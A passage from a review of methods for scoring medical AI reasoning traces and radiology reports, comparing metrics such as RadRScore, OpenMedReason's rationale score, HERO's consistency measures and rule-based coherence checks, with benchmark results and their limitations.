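Yang and colleagues tested 15 models or settings, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, LLaMA-4-Scout and versions of Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen3-VL. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort had the highest fact recall (0.599) and gave a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest hallucination score (0.085).

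The last two definitions are hard to reconcile. If "valid" meant supported by the reference, density and hallucination would add up to 1. For Gemini 3 Pro, they add up to about 0.50, so about half of its facts count as neither valid nor hallucinated. These may be true statements that do not help with the diagnosis, but that explanation is not in the definitions.

Splitting a reasoning trace into separate facts can remove the inferences that connect them. "The consolidation suggests pneumonia" might remain a single fact, or it might become "there is consolidation" and "the patient has pneumonia". If it is split, a missing or invalid inference between the two facts can't affect the score.

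In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, the patient had tick-borne encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. The model identified the key evidence (fever, an abnormal MRI, and white cells and antibodies in the spinal fluid) but diagnosed acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, an inflammatory disease that often follows an infection. Its fact recall could therefore be high even though the diagnosis was wrong. Yang and colleagues call this a "knowledge mapping error" and found it by analysing failed cases, separately from the three fact scores.

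Their results also show that longer reasoning is not necessarily better. At all three model sizes, the versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length had lower fact recall and more hallucination than the ordinary versions.

### Comparing the observations in a trace

RadRScore comes closest to applying RaTEScore's idea to reasoning. *ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with a model that answers questions about chest X-rays and writes out its reasoning. Chaoyi Wu is again a co-author.

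The reference reasoning is GPT-4o's reconstruction, based on radiologists' reports, of how a radiologist might have reasoned. GPT-4o plans which observations a question requires, looks them up in the report and writes them out as a chain of reasoning. It assumes that any finding the report does not mention was normal. Radiologists rated the chains from −10 to 10, with averages between 7.25 and 7.97, and the team removed test examples that scored below 5 on any dimension.

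To score a trace, GPT-4o extracts the clinical observations from three texts: the trace, the reference reasoning and the original report. An observation keeps its negation, as in "no pneumothorax". RadRScore is the average of three ratios:

factuality = trace observations that match the report / all trace observations

completeness = reference observations that match the trace / all reference observations

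effectiveness = trace observations that match the reference reasoning / all trace observations

Effectiveness and completeness correspond to the two directional scores in RaTEScore. But here GPT-4o decides whether two observations match, so an unrelated pair adds nothing to the score, unlike in RaTEScore.

The separate reference reasoning lets RadRScore penalise true but irrelevant premises, provided that the reference omits them. In the invented pneumonia case, suppose the reference reasoning contains two observations, consolidation and air bronchograms, while the full report also mentions a normal heart and no effusion. A trace that infers pneumonia from the normal heart and the lack of effusion has a factuality of 1, because the report contains both. Its completeness and effectiveness are 0, so its RadRScore is 0.33.

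RadRScore does not detect an invalid link between the right observations because, like RaTEScore, it ignores their order and the words that connect them. For example, if the expected observations are consolidation and air bronchograms, "Pneumonia is likely despite the consolidation and air bronchograms" scores 1, even though both findings support pneumonia. A trace that lists the two observations without explaining why they matter also scores 1.

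RadRScore also has an exception that could hide contradictions. It counts a normal observation in the trace as correct even if the observation is not in the report, because radiologists often leave out normal findings. If the report describes a pleural effusion and the trace contains "no pleural effusion", the rule as written counts the denial as correct, since it is a normal observation that is not in the report. A trace that included both the effusion and its denial would have perfect factuality. GPT-4o might treat the conflict differently in practice, but the published rule doesn't require it to.

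On the team's own benchmark, ChestX-Reasoner scored 0.531, ahead of GPT-4o (0.472), Qwen2VL-72B (0.407) and the medical model MedDr-40B (0.367). The comparison favours ChestX-Reasoner because it was trained on reasoning chains made by the same procedure as the benchmark's, with RadRScore's factuality component as a reward.

Fan and colleagues used RaTEScore only for final answers and scored the reasoning traces separately. When a question asked for all the abnormalities in an image, RaTEScore measured how well the model's answer matched the correct one. It was also the training reward for such answers.

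### Scoring inferences separately

Only OpenMedReason-Bench, from 2026, gives inferences a score of their own. Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OPENMEDREASON*, made about 1,500 test questions from images in medical publications. For each question, GPT-5 mini turns a reference trace into a checklist of three kinds of claim:

- perception, such as "there is consolidation in the right lower lobe"
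- medical knowledge, such as "pneumonia commonly causes consolidation"
- rationale, meaning an inference in this case, such as "the consolidation and fever point to pneumonia"

GPT-5 mini then checks whether a new trace addresses each claim (presence) and whether it states the claim accurately (correctness). The score for each kind of claim is presence times correctness, and the overall Trace Score is the average of the three scores.

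Suppose a trace contains every required observation and medical fact but none of the required inferences. It scores 1 for observations, 1 for medical facts and 0 for rationale, which gives a Trace Score of 0.67. That is fairly high, but the rationale score shows that the inferences are missing. None of the other automatic measures discussed so far could show this as directly.

| Model | Perception | Knowledge | Rationale | Trace Score | Correct answers (%) |
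|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.9 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.9 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.6 | 69.6 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 72.0 |
| OctoMed 7B | 47.4 | 68.3 | 63.6 | 59.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.5 | 37.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B after training on OpenMedReason | 65.2 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 77.8 | 78.5 |

The rationale score detects a missing inference if it is on the checklist, and an invalid inference if it concerns the same point as a checklist item. It does not count invalid inferences elsewhere in the trace. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 43% of the questions incorrectly, but 92% of the required inferences it addressed were accurate. Some of its wrong answers probably came from misread images, and others from inferences the checklist did not cover.

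A reasoning trace can also contain the required inferences without basing them on the image. When Baghbanzadeh and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, GPT-5 mini's rationale score fell by 46%, from 80.2 to about 43, so its traces still contained many of the required inferences. The models could presumably guess some of them from the question and the answer options.

GPT-5 mini has too many roles in this benchmark. It wrote the questions, edited the reference traces, made the checklists and graded the results, and was also one of the models tested. A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ranked the models in the same order and gave Trace Scores within 4.3 points of GPT-5 mini's. This suggests that the grading is reliable, but not that the checklists are.

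An internist reviewed 100 of the benchmark's cases and approved the answer and reference reasoning in all of them. This supports the quality of the questions, but the internist did not check the grades, so there is no evidence yet that the rationale score agrees with how clinicians judge an inference.

The best result, by the trained version of Qwen2.5-VL, needs similar caution because that model learned from traces produced by the same procedure as the references, in the same fixed format. Its largest advantage over the other models was in how many expected claims it mentioned, as one would expect from a model that has learned what such traces usually contain.

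### Radiologists' ratings of support

People can rate support directly. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 103,592 reasoning traces from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who thought aloud while reading chest X-rays. The team then compared some of these traces with traces by GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5 on 300 X-rays, half of them normal.

Three other radiologists rated the traces from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. One rating, "causal support", measures whether the observations support the conclusion. Examples are a 5 for inferring "no effusion" from sharp costophrenic angles (the lower corners of the lungs, which fluid would blunt) and a 1 for going from "no effusion" to "suspected effusion".

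| Rating | Radiologists | GPT 5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal support | 4.84 | 4.37 | 4.26 | 3.99 |
| Factuality | 4.88 | 4.19 | 3.83 | 4.12 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.17 |
| Spatial localisation | 4.88 | 3.79 | 3.50 | 4.34 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had better causal support than MedGemma 1.5 but worse factuality, and the confidence intervals do not overlap on either rating. A metric that measured factuality perfectly would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order for coherence. This is some of the clearest evidence that better factuality does not guarantee better coherence in real traces as well as in invented ones.

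These ratings are the only measure in this group that should reliably detect an invalid link between true statements, because the raters were asked to look for one. They should also detect a missing link, although a radiologist may fill in an obvious step without realising that the trace left it out. The raters' scores were within one point of each other 45% to 98% of the time, depending on the comparison.

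The human traces may have had some advantages. Spoken reasoning could be recognisable even without a name attached. Many of the radiologists also referred to the patient's history, whereas Sharma and colleagues mention giving the models only the images and a format to follow. The comparison between the three models is more reliable because they had the same task.

This comparison included no automatic metrics. Ratings like these would be a good test of RaTEScore because they separate support from factuality, unlike the older sets of radiologists' ratings.

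CheXthought also shows how much experts' reasoning varies. Sharma and colleagues compared different radiologists' reasoning traces for the same X-ray using ClinicalBERTScore, a version of BERTScore for clinical text, and found an average similarity of only 0.350. They attribute this to differences in order, detail, wording and how the radiologists presented alternative diagnoses, so much of the variation may be stylistic.

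Some of the disagreement is about the conclusions themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, radiologists' agreement was 0.90 for pleural effusion and 0.61 for consolidation, but only 0.30 for pneumonia. Radiologists infer pneumonia from what they see, and they often disagree about whether the findings justify the diagnosis. A benchmark with one expert's steps per case treats that expert's view as correct, so a model loses marks if it reasons like the radiologists who disagree.

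## Checking an output against itself

Comparing parts of the same output doesn't require an expert's text, so it can't penalize a model for reasoning differently from one particular radiologist. The simplest checks compare lists of labels, while the strictest work out what the model should have concluded from its own answers.

### Diagnoses that appear only in the impression

In *RadHiera*, Du, Yang and Li (2025) trained a model to write chest X-ray reports whose impressions agree with their findings. CheXbert separately lists the abnormalities reported as present in each section. The model gets a reward of 1 if every abnormality listed for the impression is also listed for the findings, and 0 otherwise. Averaging these values over a test set gives a consistency score.

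On MIMIC-CXR, RadHiera scored 0.851 and MedVersa, the best of the other models, scored 0.776. About one in seven RadHiera reports therefore still had a diagnosis in the impression with no counterpart in the findings.

The rule catches a diagnosis that nothing in the findings supports, but it also rejects ordinary clinical inference. CheXbert has separate labels for consolidation and pneumonia, so a radiologist who writes "consolidation" in the findings and "pneumonia" in the impression breaks the rule. An impression that only repeats the findings passes, even though McCoubrie advises radiologists not to write one. Du and colleagues give no score for the radiologists' own reports, so their results don't show how often good reports fail.

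The rule also doesn't penalize an impression for leaving out a finding. If the findings include a pneumothorax and a pleural effusion and the impression mentions only the effusion, the report passes. Du and colleagues address such omissions with a separate reward, which compares the impression with the reference impression and gives more weight to dangerous conditions. Removing that reward lowered the consistency score to 0.789, while removing the consistency reward lowered it only to 0.821. Much of the improvement therefore came from matching radiologists' diagnoses rather than from the rule.

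RadHiera's F1 for the diagnoses in its impressions was only 0.394, so many impressions that agreed with their own findings disagreed with the radiologist.

### Tracing each claim

Tracing individual claims works in both directions and takes account of more than 14 labels. The November 2026 paper *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* applied it to ARIVE, a model that inspects regions of a chest X-ray one at a time, writes down what it sees, and then composes a report. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, extracted the claims from 100 reports and the findings from their traces. The team then calculated two shares:

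support = report claims that the trace fully supports / all report claims = 572/597 = 95.8%

retention = trace findings that the report fully keeps / all positive or uncertain trace findings = 412/449 = 91.8%

The trace only partly supported 23 of the other 25 report claims, mostly because it differed on timing or certainty, and it contradicted the remaining two. The reports left out 23 of the trace's findings, including five mentions of pneumonia and four of pulmonary oedema. RadHiera's rule would not have detected these omissions. The retention figure does not show whether the model dropped a finding for good reason or by mistake.

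A radiologist also graded whether the main judgements in each report could be traced to the reasoning. Ninety of the 100 traces got the top grade of 5, and the rest got a 4.

These figures are high partly because of how the team trained ARIVE. A language model generated the training traces from radiologists' reports, so each trace had much the same content as the report that followed it. ARIVE learned to restate its trace, and a claim counts as supported if the trace already contains it. This consistency is useful, but it is not evidence that the model draws sound inferences.

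When the team removed one part of the training reward, the model's outputs became more consistent but less accurate. On 142 test cases, the version without a reward for correct labels in the final report had the highest agreement between trace and report, averaged over the 14 labels (0.911, compared with 0.887 for the full model). But it had the lowest pooled F1 against the reference reports of all the reward variants (0.463, compared with 0.505 for the full model).

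Reading the trace may help a reviewer find mistakes. The radiologist found clinically significant errors in eight of the 100 reports using only the X-ray and report, and in 11 two weeks later with the traces available. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. However, the radiologist always saw the traces in the second session, so the increase in errors found might have come from reviewing the same cases twice.

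### Conclusions that conflict with the findings

An error detector checks whether two sections of a report agree, without first reducing them to labels or claims. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on reports of cancer scans that show where the body takes up a radioactive form of sugar. These reports have a long findings section and a short conclusion, which doctors use to stage the cancer and judge whether treatment is working.

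Hospitals rarely label reporting errors, so the team created labelled errors by altering the conclusions of real reports. They swapped left and right, changed the body site, changed the severity, or replaced the conclusion with one from another patient. They chose some replacements to have the opposite disease status, such as "no FDG avid disease" after findings that described a tumour. The test set had 3,000 original reports and 8,500 altered ones.

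| Detector | Errors found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on PET/CT reports (15 million parameters) | 94.7% | 5.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the best prompt | 84.6% | 14.2% | 84.0% |
| Matching keywords and shared words | 59.9% | 23.4% | 69.9% |

Balanced accuracy weights the five error types equally and averages the result with the share of original reports judged consistent. Llama also reached 94.4% after further training on the task, so its size made no difference.

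The prompted models were sensitive to trivial changes. When the team reversed the order in which the prompt explained the answers "true" and "false", the false alarm rate of Gemma 3, another open model, rose from 16.3% to 71.1%.

Most real reports have no conflict between the conclusion and the findings, so even a false-alarm rate of 5.8% can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 40 of every 1,000 reports had such a conflict, the small model would catch about 38 of them and raise about 56 false alarms.

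The small model partly learned the specific words that the team had swapped. When the team left a pair of severity terms, such as "mild" and "severe", out of training, two sizes of the model found 1.5 to 25.9 percentage points fewer of the errors that used them.

Warr and colleagues also found seven real errors in the test reports, all of which clinicians had later corrected. The best specialised model caught all four left-right mistakes but missed two typing errors and an omitted "no". Llama also caught four of the seven and missed the omitted "no". Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a missing negation is one of the most dangerous mistakes a report can contain, and it was not one of the error types used in training.

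These detectors can flag a conclusion that doesn't fit the findings, which is closer to measuring coherence than any label rule is. But most of the altered conclusions directly contradict the findings, so the test doesn't show whether a detector would flag pneumonia inferred from a normal heart, where the statements are compatible but the finding doesn't support the conclusion.

### Grading coherence directly

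A grader can check for support as well as contradiction. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulated hospital, where a model acts as the triage nurse and then the specialist, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. One of the 13 measures, Logic Coherence, covers how complete and consistent the model's reasoning is over the whole visit. An LLM judge scores it 0, 5 or 10.

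| Model | Correct diagnosis among top three (%) | Logic Coherence | Tokens per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.8 | 20.7 | 1,089 |
| Qwen3 30B | 39.7 | 8.8 | 479 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 46.6 | 654 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 21.2 | 54.9 | 533 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 17.4 | 64.7 | 2,843 |

Across the nine models tested, diagnostic performance and coherence score were negatively correlated (Pearson r = −0.66). The model that diagnosed best had a low coherence score, and the one that diagnosed worst had the highest.

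These grades do not establish that coherent reasoning makes diagnosis worse, because they measure only the reasoning a model displays, and models differ in how much they display. Zhu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 hides its reasoning, so its grade may not reflect its real ability. Seed-OSS wrote far more than any other model, which gave the judge more reasoning to assess. The judge may also be unreliable, since Zhou and colleagues' small judge could hardly tell twelve models apart when it had no expert's steps for comparison.

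Coherence has also become a training target. Chen, Yu and colleagues (*UR2-MLLM*, 2026) trained a chest X-ray model with a reward that includes coherent reasoning as well as format, clinical accuracy and attention to the right part of the image.

### HERO's separate measures of consistency and truth

In *HERO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured self-consistency and agreement with a reference on the same outputs, so their results show how well one can substitute for the other. (The first author is Kun Zhao, not the Weike Zhao who led the work on RaTEScore.) HERO writes its observations on a chest X-ray as free text, then gives a structured list of diagnostic labels. The free text serves as the reasoning trace, but the team trained HERO to write it using the findings sections of real reports, so it contains more description than argument.

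The self-consistency score is the F1 between the labels CheXbert extracts from the trace and the labels in the model's answer. It does not use the reference report. Four other measures count diseases, treating a disease as mentioned if the trace describes it as present or possible.

Suppose the answers for a small test set contain 10 diagnoses, the traces mention 11, and the reference reports contain 12. Nine of the 10 diagnoses in the answers also appear in the traces, and five of those nine are in the references. Of the 11 diagnoses in the traces, six are in the references.

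| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported diagnosis precision | Answer diagnoses that the trace mentions and the reference confirms / all answer diagnoses | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Supported diagnosis recall | The same diagnoses / all reference diagnoses | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Unsupported diagnosis rate | Answer diagnoses that the trace does not mention / all answer diagnoses | 1/10 = 0.10 |
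| Fabricated rationale rate | Trace diseases that the reference does not confirm / all trace diseases | 5/11 = 0.45 |

The unsupported diagnosis rate, like self-consistency, uses only the model's output. The other three also need the reference.

These are the results on 2,047 MIMIC-CXR studies, next to each system's RaTEScore:

| System | RaTEScore | Self-consistency | Unsupported diagnoses | Fabricated rationale |
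|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.649 | 0.980 | 0.001 | 0.510 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.637 | 0.960 | 0.002 | 0.515 |
| LLaVA-Next (Mistral) | 0.636 | 0.947 | 0.002 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.627 | 0.953 | 0.010 | 0.516 |
| ESC-RL | 0.627 | 0.955 | 0.006 | 0.523 |
| MPO | 0.624 | 0.963 | 0.013 | 0.529 |
| EditGRPO | 0.622 | 0.947 | 0.003 | 0.561 |
| LLaVA-Next (Vicuna) | 0.617 | 0.579 | 0.499 | 0.544 |
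| DPO with HERO's rewards | 0.615 | 0.478 | 0.400 | 0.610 |
| InternVL 241B | 0.593 | 0.595 | 0.047 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.575 | 0.804 | 0.211 | 0.581 |

Six of the ten other systems had a self-consistency above 0.94, and their traces mentioned almost all of their diagnoses. But the reference did not confirm 51.5% to 56.1% of the diseases mentioned in those traces. HERO's rate was only slightly lower, at 51.0%. A trace and an answer can therefore agree almost perfectly while both include many diseases that the radiologist did not report.

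Not all of these are fabrications, because the count includes diseases mentioned in the trace only as possibilities and true findings that the radiologist left out. A perfect self-consistency score would still reveal none of the real fabrications.

The training procedure helps explain why self-consistency was so high. Kun Zhao and colleagues made the target answers by running CheXbert on the findings of real reports, and they trained several of the other systems in the same way. A model that learned this task well would label its own text much as CheXbert does, so the score mainly shows that the model can summarise what it has just written. InternVL and Qwen3.5, which had no such training, scored lower.

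Across the 11 systems, RaTEScore has a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with self-consistency and −0.72 with the fabricated rationale rate. With so few systems, the 95% interval for the correlation with self-consistency runs from about −0.10 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be zero. The stronger correlation with fabrication is unsurprising, because RaTEScore and the fabricated rationale rate both compare the trace with the same reference report.

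RaTEScore can't replace a measure of self-consistency when comparing individual systems. EditGRPO and the Vicuna version of LLaVA-Next had almost the same RaTEScore (0.622 and 0.617), but only 0.3% of EditGRPO's diagnoses were missing from its traces, compared with half of the other model's. RaTEScore could not detect this difference because it scored only the free text, without using the answers.

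**Scoring support and truth together.** HERO's training also used a score that combines the trace, the answer and the reference. For each disease, the score depends on whether the trace asserts it, whether the answer claims it and whether the reference confirms it or rules it out:

| Trace | Answer | Reference confirms it | Reference rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts it | Claims it | +1 | −0.5 |
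| Does not assert it | Claims it | +0.5 | −1 |
| Asserts it | Does not claim it | −0.5 | −1 |
| Does not assert it | Does not claim it | −1 | +1 |

The "rationale faithfulness score" is the average over diseases, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It doesn't measure faithfulness in the causal sense, because it doesn't test whether the trace led to the answer.

Suppose a trace wrongly asserts a pneumothorax. If the answer repeats the mistake, the score for that disease is −0.5. If the answer leaves the pneumothorax out, it is right about the patient but scores −1. An answer that repeats the trace's error therefore scores higher than one that avoids it. This may be reasonable if the aim is to make traces informative about answers, but it is a poor rule when the wrong answer would lead to a patient getting an unnecessary chest drain.

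HERO scored 0.773 on this measure, and the six highly consistent systems scored 0.647 to 0.661. Training partly explains the lead, because HERO was rewarded for both this score and self-consistency, and its training made smaller updates from low-scoring outputs. The second-place system, a version trained on the same rewards with DPO instead, scored 0.741 but produced a readable answer for only 36% of studies, so a high score evidently does not guarantee a usable output.

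Among the other measures, HERO improved most clearly on supported diagnosis recall, scoring 0.611 compared with 0.481 for the next best system. It found more of the diseases in the reference and mentioned them in its trace.

RaTEScore did not rise and fall with the combined score when the team switched off parts of HERO's training. The basic version scored 0.635 on RaTEScore and 0.690 on the combined score. A version without extra weight on medical terms had a lower RaTEScore (0.602) but a higher combined score (0.755). Across the nine versions tested, the correlation between the two scores was −0.19.

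### Calculating coherence from formal rules

Unlike most of medicine, the assessment of clinical trials has written rules for exactly which conclusion follows from which observations. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) uses these rules in a benchmark where a program can calculate coherence.

Reviewers of a trial ask whether flaws in its design could have distorted the result. The standard tool, RoB 2, has 22 questions in five areas, such as randomisation and missing data. Whether some questions apply depends on the answers to earlier ones. Fixed rules turn the answers in each area into a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The benchmark takes the worst of the five as the overall judgement.

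A model answers the questions and gives its own judgements. The program applies the rules to the model's answers and checks whether they lead to the same judgements. For example, if a model answers that staff knew which treatment the next patient would get, the rules rate randomisation as high risk. If the model then rates it as low risk, it has contradicted itself, whether or not its answer about the staff was true. This check separates coherence from factuality more clearly than any of the measures for radiology reports.

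| Model | Skipping questions correctly | Judgements for each area | Overall judgement | No deviation anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 0% |

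The models followed the simple rules well, including taking the worst of five judgements, but had more trouble combining several answers into one judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on departures from the planned treatment, where only 58.5% of its judgements followed from its answers.

Much of the fall to 45.1% comes from requiring consistency in all five areas at once. If a model is consistent 87.6% of the time in each area, and its mistakes are independent, it will be consistent in all five about 52% of the time (0.876⁵). Errors would compound in the same way over a long diagnostic argument, which is a good reason to check each step and not only the conclusion.

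Some deviations may not reflect muddled reasoning, because RoB 2's rules only propose a judgement for each area. Huang and colleagues also ran each model only once. Still, replacing the models' own judgements with the ones their answers implied improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, which suggests that many of the deviations were mistakes.

A second part of the benchmark, based on an older version of the tool, checks whether a model quotes the same evidence as the experts. Under a strict matching standard, 31.6% to 48.3% of all predictions were correct but lacked a close match to the experts' quotation. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses". The name is misleading, because a model might have quoted a different sentence that supports the same judgement. The rate also depends heavily on the standard, rising for Gemini 3 Flash from 3.1% when a tenth of the words must match to 46.5% when nine-tenths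 must.

In the other, more informative half of this test, even when models quoted nearly the same evidence as the experts, they reached the wrong judgement in 18.6% to 40.1% of cases. *LogicScore* (2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine, with high factual precision but poor overall reasoning.

Few diagnostic rules are this exact, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need to account for probabilities before it could assess diagnostic reasoning.

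### Comparing the text with the image

A report can leave out a large pleural effusion without contradicting itself. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) presents a checker for this problem called RAD-LINTER. An image classifier scores the X-ray for nine abnormalities, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. RAD-LINTER flags a high score if the report does not assert the finding, and a low score if it does.

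The test, from November 2026, requires a checker to use both the report and the scores. Each group has two reports and two sets of scores. For example, one report says there is atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and the other says there is none, while one set of scores is high for atelectasis and the other is low. Pairing each report with each set gives two consistent pairs and two inconsistent ones. Each report appears in one pair of each kind, and a checker that reads only the report must give the same answer for both, so it is right exactly half the time.

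Checkers that had only the text, or only the scores, got 50% because of how the test was designed, so this result does not measure how many real errors a text-only checker would miss. The design matters because an earlier version of the test, with errors inserted into the reports, let a text-only model score well. Inserted errors can leave clues in the wording, which is a reason for caution about any detector tested only on artificial errors, including those for PET/CT.

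With both inputs, RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly and got all four pairs right in 94.4% of the groups. A program that looked for keywords and negations scored 80.5% and 56.5% on the same measures. RAD-LINTER's advantage came mainly from reports that asserted a finding or expressed uncertainty about it. When a report denied a finding or didn't mention it, the two programs did about equally well.

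Cheng and colleagues generated the correct answers automatically and paired reports with scores from other patients, so these figures do not show how often the checker would find a radiologist's mistake. The image classifier can also be wrong, and if it and the report both miss an effusion, RAD-LINTER will not flag the omission.

Another way to use the image is to check a trace while the model is learning to write it. UR2-MLLM can return to a region of the X-ray when it is uncertain and then write a sentence about what it sees there. Chen and colleagues reward it according to how well the sentence fits that region:

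reward = similarity(sentence, chosen region) − average similarity(sentence, random regions of the same size)

The subtraction is needed because any sentence about the chest somewhat resembles every part of a chest X-ray. A positive reward means that the sentence fits the chosen region better than it fits an average region, but the sentence may still be false. The similarity comes from embeddings, which handle negation poorly, so "fluid at the left base" and "no fluid at the left base" might receive similar rewards for the same region.

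## Tests across cases and with altered inputs

A single output can't show whether a model reasons similarly about similar patients. It also can't show whether the stated reasoning led to the answer, which is what faithfulness means here. HERO's traces and answers agreed almost perfectly, for example, but they could do so even if something other than the trace determined the answer. To investigate either question, researchers have to compare outputs across cases, or change the input and rerun the model.

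### The same text from two models

Suppose two models receive a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and a request form that reads "pneumonia?". Both write, "The right lower lobe is consolidated. This points to pneumonia." Model A relies on the X-ray, while model B produces this text whenever the form mentions pneumonia.

If the reference report contains the same three entities (right lower lobe, consolidation and pneumonia), both traces get a RaTEScore of 1. With any other reference, their scores are still equal. RaTEScore takes only two texts as input, so how a model arrived at its text can't affect the result.

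Swapping in a normal film would distinguish the two models, because only model A would change its text. Model B would repeat its earlier text, which would score badly against the report on the normal film. RaTEScore can therefore help measure the result, but the evidence about faithfulness comes from swapping the films.

### Reasoning graphs for similar cases

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, June 2026) tested whether models reason similarly about similar cases. Many researchers think expert doctors rely on diagnostic schemas, reusable patterns that link a type of presentation to the findings worth checking. If models had such schemas, their reasoning traces for two patients with kidney disease should resemble each other more than their traces for a kidney patient and a skin patient.

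Five models (Gemini 3 Pro, the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 4.5, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) diagnosed 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts, producing 750 traces. One prompt asked for the diagnosis directly, and another told the model to argue against its leading diagnosis. The third, called structured reflection, told it to summarize the problem, test each diagnosis in a balanced way, and decide whether to defend or revise its answer.

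GPT-5.4 then converted each trace into a graph. The five node types are clinical features, diagnoses, qualifiers such as "acute-onset", features that distinguish between diagnoses, and references to evidence such as guidelines. Four of the seven edge types mark a feature as supporting a diagnosis, counting against it, distinguishing between diagnoses or triggering a reflection. The other three mark a reflection as promoting a diagnosis, demoting it or leaving it unchanged. The graphs average 47 nodes and 59 edges.

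The similarity of two graphs is a weighted average of five components. The last column gives each component's average for similar cases under structured reflection:

| Component | Weight | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs | 0.35 | 1 − the divergence between how often each pattern occurs, such as "feature supports diagnosis" | 0.875 |
| Diagnoses | 0.30 | Labels in both graphs / labels in either | 0.004 |
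| Features | 0.15 | Labels in both graphs / labels in either | 0.002 |
| Qualifiers | 0.10 | Labels in both graphs / labels in either | 0.001 |
| Depth | 0.10 | 1 − the difference in the share of edges that discriminate between diagnoses | 0.976 |

These averages combine to 0.405. The published figure is 0.456 because the main calculation treats two graphs without qualifiers as identical on the qualifier component. Either way, almost none of the similarity comes from clinical content.

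Across all models and prompts, similarity averaged 0.475 for cases in the same clinical group and 0.472 for cases in different groups. When Patel compared different models on the same case, similarity was 0.488 if both were right and 0.484 if both were wrong, which Patel takes as evidence that accuracy and reasoning structure are separate dimensions.

A less interesting explanation is that the measure mostly captures a form that all the traces share. Two models reasoning about the same patient scored only slightly higher than one model reasoning about unrelated patients. A measure that barely responds to whether the patient is the same is unlikely to detect a shared way of reasoning about different patients.

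Structured reflection increased the explicit analysis of features that distinguish between diagnoses by 33%, partly because the prompt asked for such analysis. Structured reflection did not make reasoning more consistent across cases. Compared with the direct prompt, similarity within clinical groups fell for four of the five models and barely rose for the fifth.

Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against their traces and found that 98.4% of the edges were correct and the graphs captured 94.8% of the important relationships. Plain mistakes therefore seem rare, although only one person checked.

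Inconsistent labels are a bigger problem. The extraction prompt instructs the model to record features in the trace's own words, so "leg swelling" and "peripheral oedema" count as different. The overlap in clinical content was only 0.43 when GPT-5.4 processed the same trace twice, and 0.125 when Claude Opus 4.7 did the second extraction. If two graphs of one trace have so little in common, graphs of two patients are unlikely to reveal shared reasoning even where it exists. Matching labels by embedding hardly helped.

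This kind of noise tends to hide a real similarity, so the near-equal averages are weak evidence that models lack schemas. Content overlap was tiny but slightly higher for similar cases in all 15 combinations of model and prompt (0.0021 compared with 0.0006 on average). Patel therefore claims only that the graphs contain no detectable schemas.

A single wrong edge has little effect on an average over 59 edges, but it could matter a lot to someone using a graph to check one diagnosis. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) warns that one misplaced edge where several lines of reasoning meet can corrupt the analysis of the final answer.

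Even a perfect measure of consistency would not measure good reasoning. A model that always inferred pneumonia from a normal heart would be reasoning consistently but badly. A good doctor might reason quite differently about two patients in the same group, because the groups are broad, and one contains all five lung cases. Patel had no doctors' traces for comparison, so nobody knows how consistent experts would be on this measure.

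Consistency matters for auditing because if a model's reasoning changes a lot between similar patients, a careful check of one case is a poor guide to the next.

### Consistency and impact in M3CoTBench

*M3CoTBench* (Juntao Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler measure of consistency. This paper is separate from the clinical reasoning rubrics by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo. Its benchmark has 1,079 questions about medical images, covering 24 types of examination and 13 tasks, such as diagnosis and grading.

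They sort the steps of each trace into categories: the type of examination, the visual features, the diagnosis and any further analysis. For each task, they find the model's most typical sequence of categories and compare every trace with it:

similarity = length of the longest shared sequence / length of the longer path

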